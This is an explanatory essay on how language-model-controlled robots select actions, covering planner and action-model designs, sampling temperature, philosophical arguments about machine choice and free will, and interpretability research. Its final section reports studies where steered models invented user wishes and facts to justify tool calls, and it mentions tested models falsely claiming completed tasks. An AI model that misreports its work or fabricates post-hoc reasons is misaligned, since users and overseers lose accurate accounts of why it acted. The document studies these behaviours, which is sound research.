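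They compare their tools to the actions of a classical planner, and the likeness is fairly close. Grab works only if the object exists, is within reach, and the robot is not already holding something. These conditions are like the preconditions of a STRIPS operator, but STRIPS checks its preconditions in a model of the world before the robot moves, whereas Grab checks them when the command arrives. Unlike STRIPS, the language model also has no explicit list of what is currently true, so it must work out from the text so far that the mug it picked up two steps ago is no longer on the table. This tracking can fail, and the tested models sometimes claimed success at tasks they had not completed.

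The simulation also makes the job easier than it would be in a real home. The software takes the list of objects directly from the simulator, so the robot cannot mistake a bar of soap for a sponge, and an object attaches to the arm once the arm is close enough. These shortcuts limit what we can learn about grasping from the experiment, but the loop works the same way on real hardware. Butter-Bench, a test of language models on household errands, runs such a loop on a robot vacuum cleaner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Google DeepMind model sends commands to Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which then fetches a bag of popcorn.

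In this design, the selection happens while the model is producing text. At each point, the software either takes the most probable next piece of text or draws one at random, which is called sampling. Suppose that when the first line of reasoning begins, the text has a 0.7 chance of leading to the kitchen and a 0.2 chance of leading to the bathroom. With sampling, the robot would drive to the bathroom in about one run in five, even if everything else were the same. Once the model has written "I will try the kitchen", however, the command that follows is almost certain to name the kitchen, so the room may be selected several words before the command.

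The software usually calls the model once for each command, although the model produces many pieces of text in each call. It can call the model less often if the model writes code. A short program could send the robot to the kitchen, the bathroom and the laundry in turn and stop it at the first room where the camera detects a sponge. The model would write this program in one call, and an "if" statement in it would then determine where the robot stops. Shaji and colleagues preferred separate tool calls because they wanted consistent behaviour built from well-defined actions. NASA's Perseverance rover is an extreme case of planning ahead, since it has driven on Mars along waypoints that a language model wrote in advance.

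### Movements as output

In all the systems above, someone has to program or train "pick up the sponge" as a separate skill or tool. A vision-language-action model doesn't require this, because it takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movement directly.

RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, showed that a network built to produce text could control a robot with few changes. The researchers started with a model that could already answer questions about images and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. They wrote each recorded movement as a short string of numbers, so the network could learn to continue an instruction with a movement, as it had learned to continue a question with an answer.

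This string is made of action tokens. A token is the unit of text that a language model produces at each step, and RT-2 uses eight of them for one movement. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three its rotation, one how far it should open, and one whether the task is over. Each of the seven tokens that describe the movement can take 256 values. Suppose one of them covers movements from 5 centimetres backwards to 5 centimetres forwards. The step between neighbouring values is then about 0.4 millimetres, and if the values run from 0 to 255, number 179 means roughly 2 centimetres forwards. Ordinary software converts the tokens back into distances and angles and passes them to the arm.

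RT-2 selects each token through the same calculation of probabilities that selects words in a conversation. Seven tokens with 256 values each allow more than 10<sup>16</sup> different movements, compared with the 551 entries on SayCan's list. But none of these movements is a course of action in the everyday sense. If there are two sponges on the table, RT-2 can start moving the gripper to the left without outputting anything that means "the left one", and an observer may need to see several movements before it is clear which sponge the gripper is heading for.

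The largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three movements a second. Many robot arms need around 50 commands a second to move smoothly. Newer models therefore output a series of upcoming movements at once, called an action chunk. The model π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces chunks of 50 movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them over several steps into a smooth series, without using tokens for the movements. On robots that take 50 commands a second, the software executes 25 of the movements, which takes half a second, and then runs the network again with new images.

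During that half second, the arm carries out preset movements, and only its joint sensors correct it, as in a welding arm. If someone takes the sponge away a tenth of a second after the last picture, the arm will keep reaching for it for at least another four tenths of a second. A longer chunk requires fewer calls to the network but leaves the arm unable to respond to what the camera picks up for longer.

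Shaji and colleagues class vision-language-action models such as π0 as reactive, arguing that they cannot reason or deliberate. This seems right for a model that goes straight from image to movement, even if it outputs actions in chunks, because a chunk contains the arm's next movements but no prediction of their effects. The label fits less well when the model writes text before producing movements, as DeepThinkVLA and some of Google DeepMind's newer models do.

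### A slow planner and a fast controller

A language model generates text too slowly to control an arm as it moves, so engineers have divided the work between two networks, one that plans and one that controls the movement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots now have this design.

Google DeepMind's robotics team gives a detailed account of one such system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). Its example is a robot that has to pack a suitcase for a trip to London, and the work goes down through several levels:

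1. The planner, a model that takes in images and text, looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and works out which clothes to pack.
2. It sends the action model an instruction in ordinary words, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The action model, which is a vision-language-action model, splits the instruction into parts that take a few seconds each. One of them is picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
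4. It can split these again into small motions, such as moving the gripper to the left or closing it.
5. It outputs the movements for the motors.

The planner uses the action model as a tool. It observes, reasons and commands in the same loop as before, but its commands go to a vision-language-action model instead of a program like Grab. The main difference is that a command can be any sentence. The planner can send "fold the jacket with the hood tucked in" even if nobody has defined that skill, though the action model may not be able to carry it out.

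The action model's text is much more concrete than the planner's. In one published trace, it gives the next step as picking up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand and describes the left arm moving forward. Once the hand has the ball, the next step becomes putting it in a white bag. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* explains that this text helps by splitting the network's work into two stages. The network first uses what it learned from images and language to break a task such as "sort the clothes by colour" into small steps. It then turns a step such as "move the gripper to the left" into numbers, which is a much simpler mapping than going from the whole task to numbers at once.

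The successor that Google DeepMind released in July 2026 has the same two parts. Parada writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that the action model can now control an entire humanoid robot, including its legs, and that the planner can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The planner has no direct connection to the motors. Its technical summary, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output.

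The planner must also recognise when a step is finished, because the action model then needs a new instruction. Hansen and Xu tested this in two ways. When the planner had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, it was right 57.4 percent of the time, which is well above the 20 percent expected from random guessing but leaves many errors. When it had to find the frame in which something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was right 91.3 percent of the time, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is impressive for video understanding, but a delay of that length could still make the cup overflow, because an arm that takes 50 commands a second would execute about 48 of them in that time.

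Hansen and Xu also say that the planner can work out the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which avoids pauses between steps. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* makes the same generation of robots seem slow, with pauses before moves that people make without thinking. Both descriptions could be accurate for different tasks, but the claim of smooth operation comes from the company that sells the model.

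The latest version, which Parada introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) in November, still separates planning from movement. At Mercedes-Benz factories, humanoid robots running it take loose parts out of containers and arrange them in trays in the order each car requires. The reasoning model follows the workflow and the action model controls the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Google reports a 96 percent success rate, which is good evidence of reliable handling, but the production line sets the order of the parts, so the planner has little to choose.

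The new version of Google DeepMind's AI for robots runs on cloud servers, which further delays commands to the robot, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Google DeepMind also offers a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself. Its *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes this as a model for handling objects and says it runs efficiently on local devices.

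The two levels can also be connected without words. In Helix, a system that the robot company Figure presented in 2025, the larger network runs seven to nine times a second and passes a list of numbers to a smaller one, which updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. This leaves no written plan for anyone to read or change.

### Who supplies the options

These designs differ in how much people, rather than networks, determine the robot's options. In the table, "low-level controller" means whatever runs beneath the last network or program listed in a row as composing something.

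| Design | What people list beforehand | What the model composes | What the low-level controller settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill scoring, as in SayCan | Every skill | The order of the skills, one at a time | The path of the gripper and wheels, and when the skill ends |
| Command loop, as in Shaji and colleagues' system | The tools and the places on the map | The reasoning, the details of each command and their order | The route and the movement of the arm |
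| Single vision-language-action model, as in RT-2 | The range and fineness of each movement | Each movement | How much power each motor needs to get there |
| Planner and action model, as in Gemini Robotics | The planner's tools | Instructions in ordinary words, then the movements | How much power each motor needs to get there |

A robot with a fixed list of skills can still combine them in many ways. SayCan's 551 skills allow about 50 trillion sequences of five, and nobody at Google wrote them out. Most of them make no sense, and SayCan never compares complete sequences, but it still produces its own combination for a spilled drink. In a command loop, the model can write free text, but the available commands can still limit what the robot does. The model may write that the sponge is probably in the garage, but Move-To cannot take the robot there if the garage is not on the map.

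The controller determines many details of the robot's movement that never appear in the language model's text. If there is a chair in the hallway, the sponge robot has to pass it on the left or the right. In a command loop, the model writes only "move to the kitchen", and the route-finding program picks the side, perhaps because that path is ten centimetres shorter. If someone later asks the robot why it went left, the model can write a plausible answer, but it was not involved in that decision and may not have received any information about the chair.

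## Whether selecting an output is a choice

If the sponge robot's language model produces "go to the kitchen" when "go to the bathroom" was also possible, the software has selected one command over another. A machine that shuffles cards and deals one from the top also selects a card, but nobody thinks it chooses one. Whether the robot does more than select depends on how the commands get their probabilities and what happens afterwards.

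### Scores, probabilities and temperature

Suppose the robot has only three commands, each a single piece of text. The network gives "kitchen" a score of 2, "bathroom" a score of 1 and "ask someone" a score of 0. Scores can be any numbers, so the software converts them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*(command) = e<sup>score/*T*</sup> / (sum of e<sup>score/*T*</sup> over all commands)

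*T* is the temperature, a setting that people usually fix in advance. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores (rows may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding):

| Temperature | Kitchen | Bathroom | Ask someone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
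| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At zero, the formula would require dividing by zero, so the software instead takes the command with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

At any other temperature, it draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.67 sends the robot to the kitchen, one between 0.67 and 0.91 sends it to the bathroom, and a higher one makes it ask. Computers usually calculate such numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed produces the same series of numbers, so an engineer who has recorded the seed can, in principle, repeat a run exactly.

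Temperature doesn't change which command is most likely, only how much more likely it is than the others. The kitchen is 2.7 times as likely as the bathroom at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Two other common settings remove options altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable pieces of text, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top candidates whose combined probability passes a threshold. An engineer who sets *k* to 2, or the threshold to 0.9, takes away the robot's option of asking for help, although the network gave that command a probability of 0.09.

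### What a random draw adds

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues that a language model does not choose when it samples an output. He accepts that the same prompt can lead to different outputs, and that this looks a little like picking among alternatives. But he thinks randomness only makes an output undetermined, without making the system its author. In his view, an action is free because it belongs to the agent, whether or not it is predictable.

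In two runs of the sponge robot, the request, the camera image and the scores are identical, but the random number is 0.40 in one run and 0.80 in the other, so the robot goes to the kitchen in one and to the bathroom in the other. The random number is the only correct explanation for this difference, which has nothing to do with sponges or bathrooms.

Randomness even interferes with control as List defines it, which requires that the robot would do the same thing with the same goal in similar circumstances. If its goal is to look in the place that scores best, it does so in about 67 of 100 runs at a temperature of 1, 87 at 0.5, and all 100 at zero. If sampling gave a model its freedom, the robot would become freer as the engineer raised the temperature and it headed for worse places more often, which seems backwards.

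Keshet is right that a random draw is not enough for a choice, but a system that uses one can still make a choice. Someone who narrows a long menu to two dishes and then flips a coin has chosen something, even though the coin flip determined which dish arrives. Whether the robot does anything comparable depends on where its scores come from.

Keshet says the scores come from training a network to predict the next piece of text in a large body of human writing. On this account, the kitchen's score of 2 reflects how often people continue such texts with "kitchen", and the network has no grasp of whether the kitchen is a good place to look. He adds that training does not involve sampling, which is true of the initial training but not of a later stage. As Wong mentions, developers also train conversational models such as ChatGPT by reinforcement learning with human feedback. In this stage, the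 model produces sample answers, and the training makes highly rated ones more probable. Afterward, a score can partly reflect how highly similar outputs were rated, which is closer to an evaluation than a count of what people tend to write.

The evaluation behind an output may still have happened during training, the process to which Kenton and colleagues mostly attribute a frozen network's goal-directedness. The network would then store the results of many comparisons without making any itself, much as a table of best opening moves contains the work of the chess players who compiled it.

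### Comparing before drawing

Many systems now generate several candidate outputs and select among them. Keshet discusses such systems, including models that write out intermediate steps, models that produce many answers and take the most frequent one, and models that search a tree of possible continuations. He grants that the results can resemble structured reasoning, but he denies that the systems deliberate. They usually select by likelihood, agreement among the candidates or a scoring procedure that someone else defined, and he argues that they don't recognise the candidates as competing reasons in any of these cases.

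For majority voting, his verdict seems correct. Suppose the sponge robot's software draws several commands at a temperature of 1 and follows the majority. The kitchen gets a majority about 79 percent of the time with five draws and about 96 percent of the time with 25. Voting therefore has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, since both make the software select the network's most probable command more reliably. No step compares what the robot would find in the two rooms.

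The case is different if the model first writes down what would probably happen in each room, and the scores of 2, 1 and 0 rate these predicted results. Suppose someone then mentions having cleaned the bathtub and left the sponge there. The predicted result for the bathroom improves, and its score rises from 1 to 4. At a temperature of 1, the probability that the robot goes to the bathroom rises from 0.24 to 0.87. The software still draws a random number at the end, but the remark explains the increase through its effect on the comparison of predicted results. The objection that randomness is not authorship doesn't apply to that comparison.

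Keshet would still say that the robot does not choose, because it does not understand the alternatives as reasons or endorse one of them. But this objection would apply equally at a temperature of zero, so it no longer depends on sampling and rests on his wider claim that choice requires commitments language models cannot have. His point about scoring procedures is also weaker than it looks, because people don't invent their standards from nothing either. Many of them come from hunger and upbringing.

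Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, reaches the opposite conclusion from an experiment that eliminated random draws by setting the temperature to zero. Porter presented language models with moral dilemmas, then introduced new circumstances such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The hypothesis that the models respond to reasons would have failed if their answers had stayed the same. The answers changed, and Porter takes this as evidence of a form of free will that can exist in a deterministic system.

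However, this test is too easy to pass. Any system whose output depends on its input may answer differently when the input changes, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window. A better test would also include changes that should not affect the answer. If news about the bathtub sends the robot to the bathroom, but news about the colour of the bathtub sends it there just as often, the robot is responding to the word "bathtub". Porter also requires that a system experience discomfort when its decisions conflict, and revised answers cannot show that it does.

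### McCarthy's deterministic chooser

Computer scientists distinguished what a program can do from what it will do long before language models existed. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out to design a program that decides what to do by inferring that a strategy will achieve its goal. Such a program has to consider strategies it will reject, so it needs a notion of an action that it can take but won't.

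Their solution treats the world as a set of interacting parts. A part can bring about a result if one of its outputs would lead to that result, given the state of the other parts, even if the part will never produce that output. At a temperature of zero, the sponge robot's model will always write "kitchen" if that command has the highest score. In this sense, the model can still get the robot to the bathroom, because the robot would go there if the model wrote "bathroom".

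What a system can do depends on whether we count its output as the language model's command or the robot's movement. If a wheel motor is broken, the model can still send the command to go to the bathroom, but the robot cannot drive there. The question "Could it have gone to the bathroom?" may therefore have different answers for the model and for the whole machine.

John McCarthy (2000), who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later applied this idea to free will. He thought that useful robots would need free will similar to ours, and that engineers would have to design it into them. He thought free will came in degrees and in different kinds, and he distinguished having choices from being conscious of having them. His interest was practical, since a robot that has found no sponge in the kitchen could learn from the thought that it might have gone to the bathroom instead.

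In its simplest form, McCarthy's mechanism has two parts. One works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other determines which action is preferable and carries it out. Both can be fully deterministic. The options need to be open only in the sense that the mechanism treats several actions as possible while comparing them. McCarthy suggested that our own feeling of freedom arises because we can observe the stage when we have identified the options but not yet settled on one.

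By this standard, a thermostat has no choices, because it doesn't represent what would happen if it left the heater off. STRIPS, the planner that controlled the robot Shakey, has choices in a limited way, since it stops at the first plan that works. A chess computer that works through its legal moves and compares the resulting positions clearly has choices. SayCan scores a list of skills, which is something like selecting among options, but it predicts very little about what each skill would lead to.

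The sponge robot would meet the standard if it wrote down what it expected to find in each room and picked the room on that basis. If it had already settled on the kitchen and wrote the comparison afterwards, the text would describe a mechanism like McCarthy's but would have played no part in the selection. A robot that writes nothing could also meet the standard if its network represents the alternatives and their results internally, but this would be much harder to check.

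McCarthy's account has the advantage that an engineer can check whether a program makes choices by looking at how it works. Its weakness is that it counts even very simple programs, such as a ten-line script that adds up the prices of two shopping baskets and orders the cheaper one. Many people would hesitate to say that such a script chooses.

### One program, two levels of description

Some people will object that a deterministic program never has alternatives. At a temperature of zero, or with a known seed, the exact state of the robot's computer and its inputs determine the next command. Almost 60 percent of the professional philosophers in a survey that List cites think free will is compatible with determinism. But many of them reconcile the two by dropping the requirement of alternatives, which List wants to keep.

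He replies that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose the sponge robot can be in any of four exact states, each of which leads to one result. This is an invented example with the temperature at zero:

| Exact state | Wording of the request | Light in the hallway | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Bring a sponge" | Morning | Goes to the kitchen |
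| B | "Bring a sponge" | Evening | Goes to the kitchen |
| C | "Bring me a sponge" | Morning | Goes to the kitchen |
| D | "Bring me a sponge" | Evening | Goes to the bathroom |

At the level of goals and beliefs, all four states are the same. The robot has the goal of delivering a sponge, and it represents the kitchen and the bathroom as places where one might be. Given only this description, it may go to either room, although its exact state allows only one. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the level of its circuits and still have alternatives at the level of its goals, and he thinks the level of goals is the relevant one for questions about choice.

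He uses the same distinction to answer the objection that an AI system is only a mechanism. Dennett has pointed out that a human body consists of about a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless little machine, so if having mindless parts ruled out choice, people would not make choices either.

But the argument about levels applies to any system that we can describe at different levels, as List acknowledges, and not only to agents. "The coin is in the air" also describes many exact states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. The coin has two possible outcomes at this level, but it doesn't choose between them. The argument therefore answers the objection from determinism but leaves open whether the sponge robot is any more of a chooser than the coin. To show that a system chooses, List relies on a further claim, that the best explanation of its behaviour describes it as an agent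 selecting among options.

In *Compatibilist Libertarianism* (2022), a reply to List's earlier work on human free will, John Daniel Wright agrees that a deterministic system can be indeterministic at a higher level, but doubts that this gives us the right kind of alternative. List takes his notion of possibility from theories such as decision theory, which explain what people do given what they want. These theories do not try to justify blame, so the sense in which people "could have done otherwise" in them may not be the sense that blame requires. Wright also argues that microscopic physical facts sometimes do limit what we would ordinarily call possible for a person.

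We can set aside the objection about blame, since we only want to know whether the robot selected the kitchen for a reason. The objection about physical facts is harder to dismiss. An engineer who knows that the robot is in state B can say, with some justification, that it was never going to go to the bathroom that evening. List could answer that she is talking about the robot's exact state, while someone who says it could have gone there is talking about its goals, so both statements would be true. Which description we need depends on our purpose. An engineer looking for a bug needs to know the exact state, while someone planning to put a sign on the bathroom door needs to know the goals.

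For List, a robot can be easy to predict and still make choices. List himself dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else in restaurants, so his friends know what he will order, but the order is still his choice.

### When an explanation needs a chooser

List says that an explanation in terms of goals assumes that the system has several options, somehow evaluates them in view of a goal, and takes one of them on that basis. If we explain the sponge robot's trip this way, we assume that it had alternatives. So if no other explanation is as good, we have a reason to believe that the alternatives are real.

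In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List defends human free will with an argument of this type, which philosophers call an indispensability argument. Wright compares it with the case for electrons, which physicists cannot see but accept as real because their best theories depend on them.

For AI systems too, List at first required that viewing the system as a chooser be indispensable, but in the March 2025 version of his paper he requires only that it be "explanatorily superior" to not doing so. Thermostats and chess computers fail both tests. The temperature sensor and the switch explain why a thermostat turns on the heating, and this explanation is simpler than saying that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer and chooses to turn on the heating.

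The chess computer is a harder case than List's main text suggests. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible positions, so nobody could write out his rule by listing which position follows each one. The only practical way to state the rule is to say that the next position is the one that maximises the program's objective function, which brings back the goal that the rule was meant to leave out. List mentions this difficulty in a footnote but does not change his verdict.

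List's earlier work creates a further problem for that verdict. He and Philip Pettit proposed that a system is an agent if it represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts to remove any difference between the two. *Instrumental Robots* applies these conditions to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, and finds that it probably meets them, partly because they are easy to meet. If explaining an agent's behaviour always assumes alternatives, as List argues, then a Go program that counts as an agent should count as having alternatives too. He can avoid this conclusion by also requiring that the goal-based explanation be better than rival explanations, but then the verdict on game-playing programs depends on how good those rival explanations are.

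The quality of an explanation that mentions goals may depend on who is giving it. Suppose Ana has watched the sponge robot for a week, and Ben has the network's weights, a record of every input and the random seed. Ana can't predict the robot without thinking about its goals, but Ben can by running an exact copy. If the robot makes choices only when nobody can do without talk of choice, it would make choices while only Ana is watching and stop when Ben runs his copy, even though nothing about the robot has changed. List runs into this difficulty when he writes that a complex AI system might qualify because explanations that don't mention goals are "practically infeasible". What is feasible depends on the available computers and on access to the company's records.

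Part of this has a good answer, because Ben can use his copy to predict where the robot will go, but not to explain why. The copy drives to the kitchen too, and we can ask why it does. If Ben wants to know what the robot would do if the kitchen door were locked, or if someone had asked for a towel, he has to run the copy again for each case. Ana's explanation covers all of these cases at once, and it remains just as good when Ben knows more than she does. This answer works better with List's later wording, under which the question is which explanation is better, not whether Ben could manage without Ana's.

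But which explanation is better depends on the standard, and standards can conflict. List mentions, in discussing control, that an explanation should fit the evidence, be informative and be economical. Ben's simulation fits the evidence perfectly but is far from economical. Orseau and colleagues offer one way to weigh fit against simplicity numerically, though their results also depend on which descriptions the observer compares.

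List can also reply that a good explanation is only evidence of agency. Ben's records could then change what we have reason to believe about the robot without changing whether it makes choices. Dennett could not say this so easily, because he thinks being an agent is just being successfully predictable from the intentional stance. Critics complain that his account makes agency depend on the observer.

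Keshet makes that complaint about language models. He thinks the intentional stance describes how people anticipate a system's behaviour and leaves open whether the system's states mean anything to the system itself. This is a stronger objection to Dennett's definition than to using successful prediction as evidence, since evidence can be good without being conclusive. If architecture matters as well as behaviour, as Wong argues, Ben's records would also be useful because they could show whether the network represents both rooms before the robot sets off.

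### A Minecraft player and an imagined drone

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply these ideas to systems run by language models. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, combines Dennett's intentional stance with List's three conditions into what he calls functional free will. A system has it if an observer can understand and predict what the system does only by assuming that it makes choices. Martela distinguishes this from physical free will, which concerns whether anything is not determined by physical processes.

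One of his two examples is Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build things. A language model proposes the next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and writes code to carry it out. If the code fails, the model uses feedback from the game to revise it. Voyager saves working code in a library for later use. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* cites Voyager as a system in which the language model both plans and executes, and which improves its skills through its own experiments.

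It is reasonable to explain Voyager's behavior in terms of goals. Its program is a loop that gets a task from the model, runs the code and returns the errors, but we cannot predict from this description whether Voyager will next dig for iron or cook a pig. We can predict that it will dig for iron if we know that it needs a better pickaxe and has found iron. Voyager also fits McCarthy's idea of a chooser to the extent that it considers several tasks and their likely results before it picks one.

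Voyager's behavior could also have a simpler explanation. Minecraft largely dictates the order of progress, because a player needs wood before stone tools and stone tools before iron ones. A printed guide to the game might predict much of what Voyager does without ascribing any goals to it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could change the game's recipes so that the usual next step no longer helps the player progress, and tell the model about the change. If Voyager then skipped that step, the guide's prediction would be wrong, while the explanation in terms of goals would still fit.

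Martela's other example is Spitenik, a killer drone he invented for the paper. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, it has the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. A drone that pursued targets, adapted its plans and acted on them in the way he describes would have free will by his criteria. The thought experiment can clarify this implication, and readers can ask whether they accept it. But Martela decides what Spitenik does, so its behaviour cannot be evidence about real drones.

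Neither example is a physical robot that anyone observed. One is fictional, and the other, Voyager, acts in a game whose software reports the outcome of each command, so it never has to deal with a slipping wheel or a blurred camera image. Martela nevertheless considers both cases broadly applicable to current agents that run on language models. This may be true, but the two cases are not enough to establish it.

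He also told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that we have to judge free will from the outside because we can never observe anything from the inside. This is plausible if he means experience, but engineers can read Voyager's instructions, its stored code and all the text its model writes. They can also test whether it compares tasks before picking one. An account based only on behaviour leaves out this evidence.

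*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to List, reserves "strong free will" for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in light of values, which it argues requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt. It places present AI systems at a lower level, functional autonomy, where a system pursues fixed ends flexibly. Voyager sets its own tasks, but people wrote the general aim those tasks serve, which is to discover as many different things in the game as possible. By the paper's standard, choosing between iron and a pig would not be enough for strong free will.

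They also accuse List of treating descriptions in terms of goals as convenient summaries that cause nothing. This misreads him, since he holds that goals and beliefs can be the causes that make the difference to what a system does. Their practical worry is more convincing. If any sufficiently complex system counts as free, a company could say that the system, not the company, made the decision. Martela rejects that inference by comparing an AI system to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible for what it did.

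## Whether the decision comes before the written reasoning

Suppose the sponge robot writes "sponges are usually near the sink, so I will try the kitchen" and then drives to the kitchen. The written reasoning may have led to the drive, or the network may have settled on the kitchen before it wrote the first word. If it had already settled, the sentence could still accurately report why, or it could be an excuse that the network would have replaced with another if it had settled on the bathroom. We cannot tell which by reading the sentence, so researchers have looked at what happens inside the network before and during the writing.

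### Reading and steering activations

As a language model processes each piece of text, it calculates thousands of numbers in a series of layers. These numbers are called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them. To build one for the sponge robot, an engineer could record the activations at the moment when the robot has received a request but has not yet written anything. She would do this for several hundred requests, note where the robot went each time, and fit the formula

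*p*(kitchen) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*)</sup>)

Here *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the activations. The fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that *p* is high before trips to the kitchen and low before other trips. She would then test the probe on new trips.

Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly picked kitchen trip than to a randomly picked trip elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

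A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about the decision, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of probing. For example, the activations may also contain information about the light in the hallway, even if the light has no effect on where the robot goes.

Steering tests whether the information affects the decision. The engineer averages the activations before kitchen trips and before bathroom trips, then subtracts the bathroom average from the kitchen average. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (3, 1) before kitchen trips and (1, 2) before bathroom trips. The difference, (2, −1), is the direction from "bathroom" to "kitchen". If the activations are now (1.5, 2), adding half of this direction changes them to (2.5, 1.5), which is closer to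 the kitchen average. The direction matters for the decision if this change makes the robot drive to the kitchen more often and an equally large change in an unrelated direction does not.

### Tool calls that a probe could predict

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used both methods on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are reasoning models, trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The models had to decide whether to call a tool. Each request in the two test sets, When2Call and BFCL, came with descriptions of any available tools. Sometimes one of them fitted the request, and sometimes it was better for the model to reply without a tool, for instance by saying that it couldn't help.

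Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three of them. The predictions became less reliable early in the reasoning and were almost perfect by its end. The decision the probe predicted before the reasoning matched the one at the end more than 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

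For the steering experiment, Esakkiraja and colleagues used 100 new requests for each model, test set and direction. This is how often the decision changed at the strongest setting:

| Model and test set | Steered away from calling | Steered towards calling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

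The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 percent, though the lowest figure at this setting is 11 percent. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so the effect depended on which direction was used.

The reasoning usually followed the steering. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model writes that it cannot play music and tells the user so. With steering, it identifies the same problem but then treats the volume tool as the way to play the song and sets the volume to 100. Two other language models judged such pairs of responses. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, settings or wishes of the user to support the call. When steering stopped a call,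 the steered models' reasoning more often showed long hesitation or wavering.

This is good evidence that a model can write a justification for a decision that has a quite different cause, but weaker evidence that the decision was final before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they also added it while the model was writing, so the steering may have had its effect at any point. With the reasoning switched off, the same steering changed only 18 to 29 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions, compared with 26 to 62 percent with reasoning. If the text only justified a settled decision, we would not expect switching it off to weaken the steering. The text may have carried part of the effect, although a longer output also gives the steering more tokens to act on.

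*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about the moment of the tool call. Researchers took prompts that ask for analysis and replaced the value of a single internal feature with its value on matching prompts that ask for execution. They did this at the position where the network predicts its next token. The model then called a tool in 37.0 percent of 200 cases, against 6.5 percent with a control feature. The feature helps to start a tool call, but the experiment doesn't show when the decision began to form.

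### Easy and hard questions

The less a model needs written reasoning to answer a question, the earlier it seems to settle on an answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put four kinds of yes-or-no question to five models that follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning. One of the models, Gemma 2 9B, was about equally good at spotting anachronisms with and without written reasoning (88 and 87 percent correct), and a probe could predict its answer before it wrote any reasoning with an AUROC of 0.999. On logic puzzles, reasoning raised its accuracy from 65 to 90 percent, and the early probe's AUROC was only 0.878, so the model apparently worked out more of those answers in the text.

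Cox and colleagues also changed the reasoning. When they replaced it with three dots, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with flawed reasoning that pointed to the opposite answer, 52 to 78 percent of the answers about anachronisms changed. The models often followed bad reasoning even on these questions, which they could answer without any reasoning. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasons can still overturn them.

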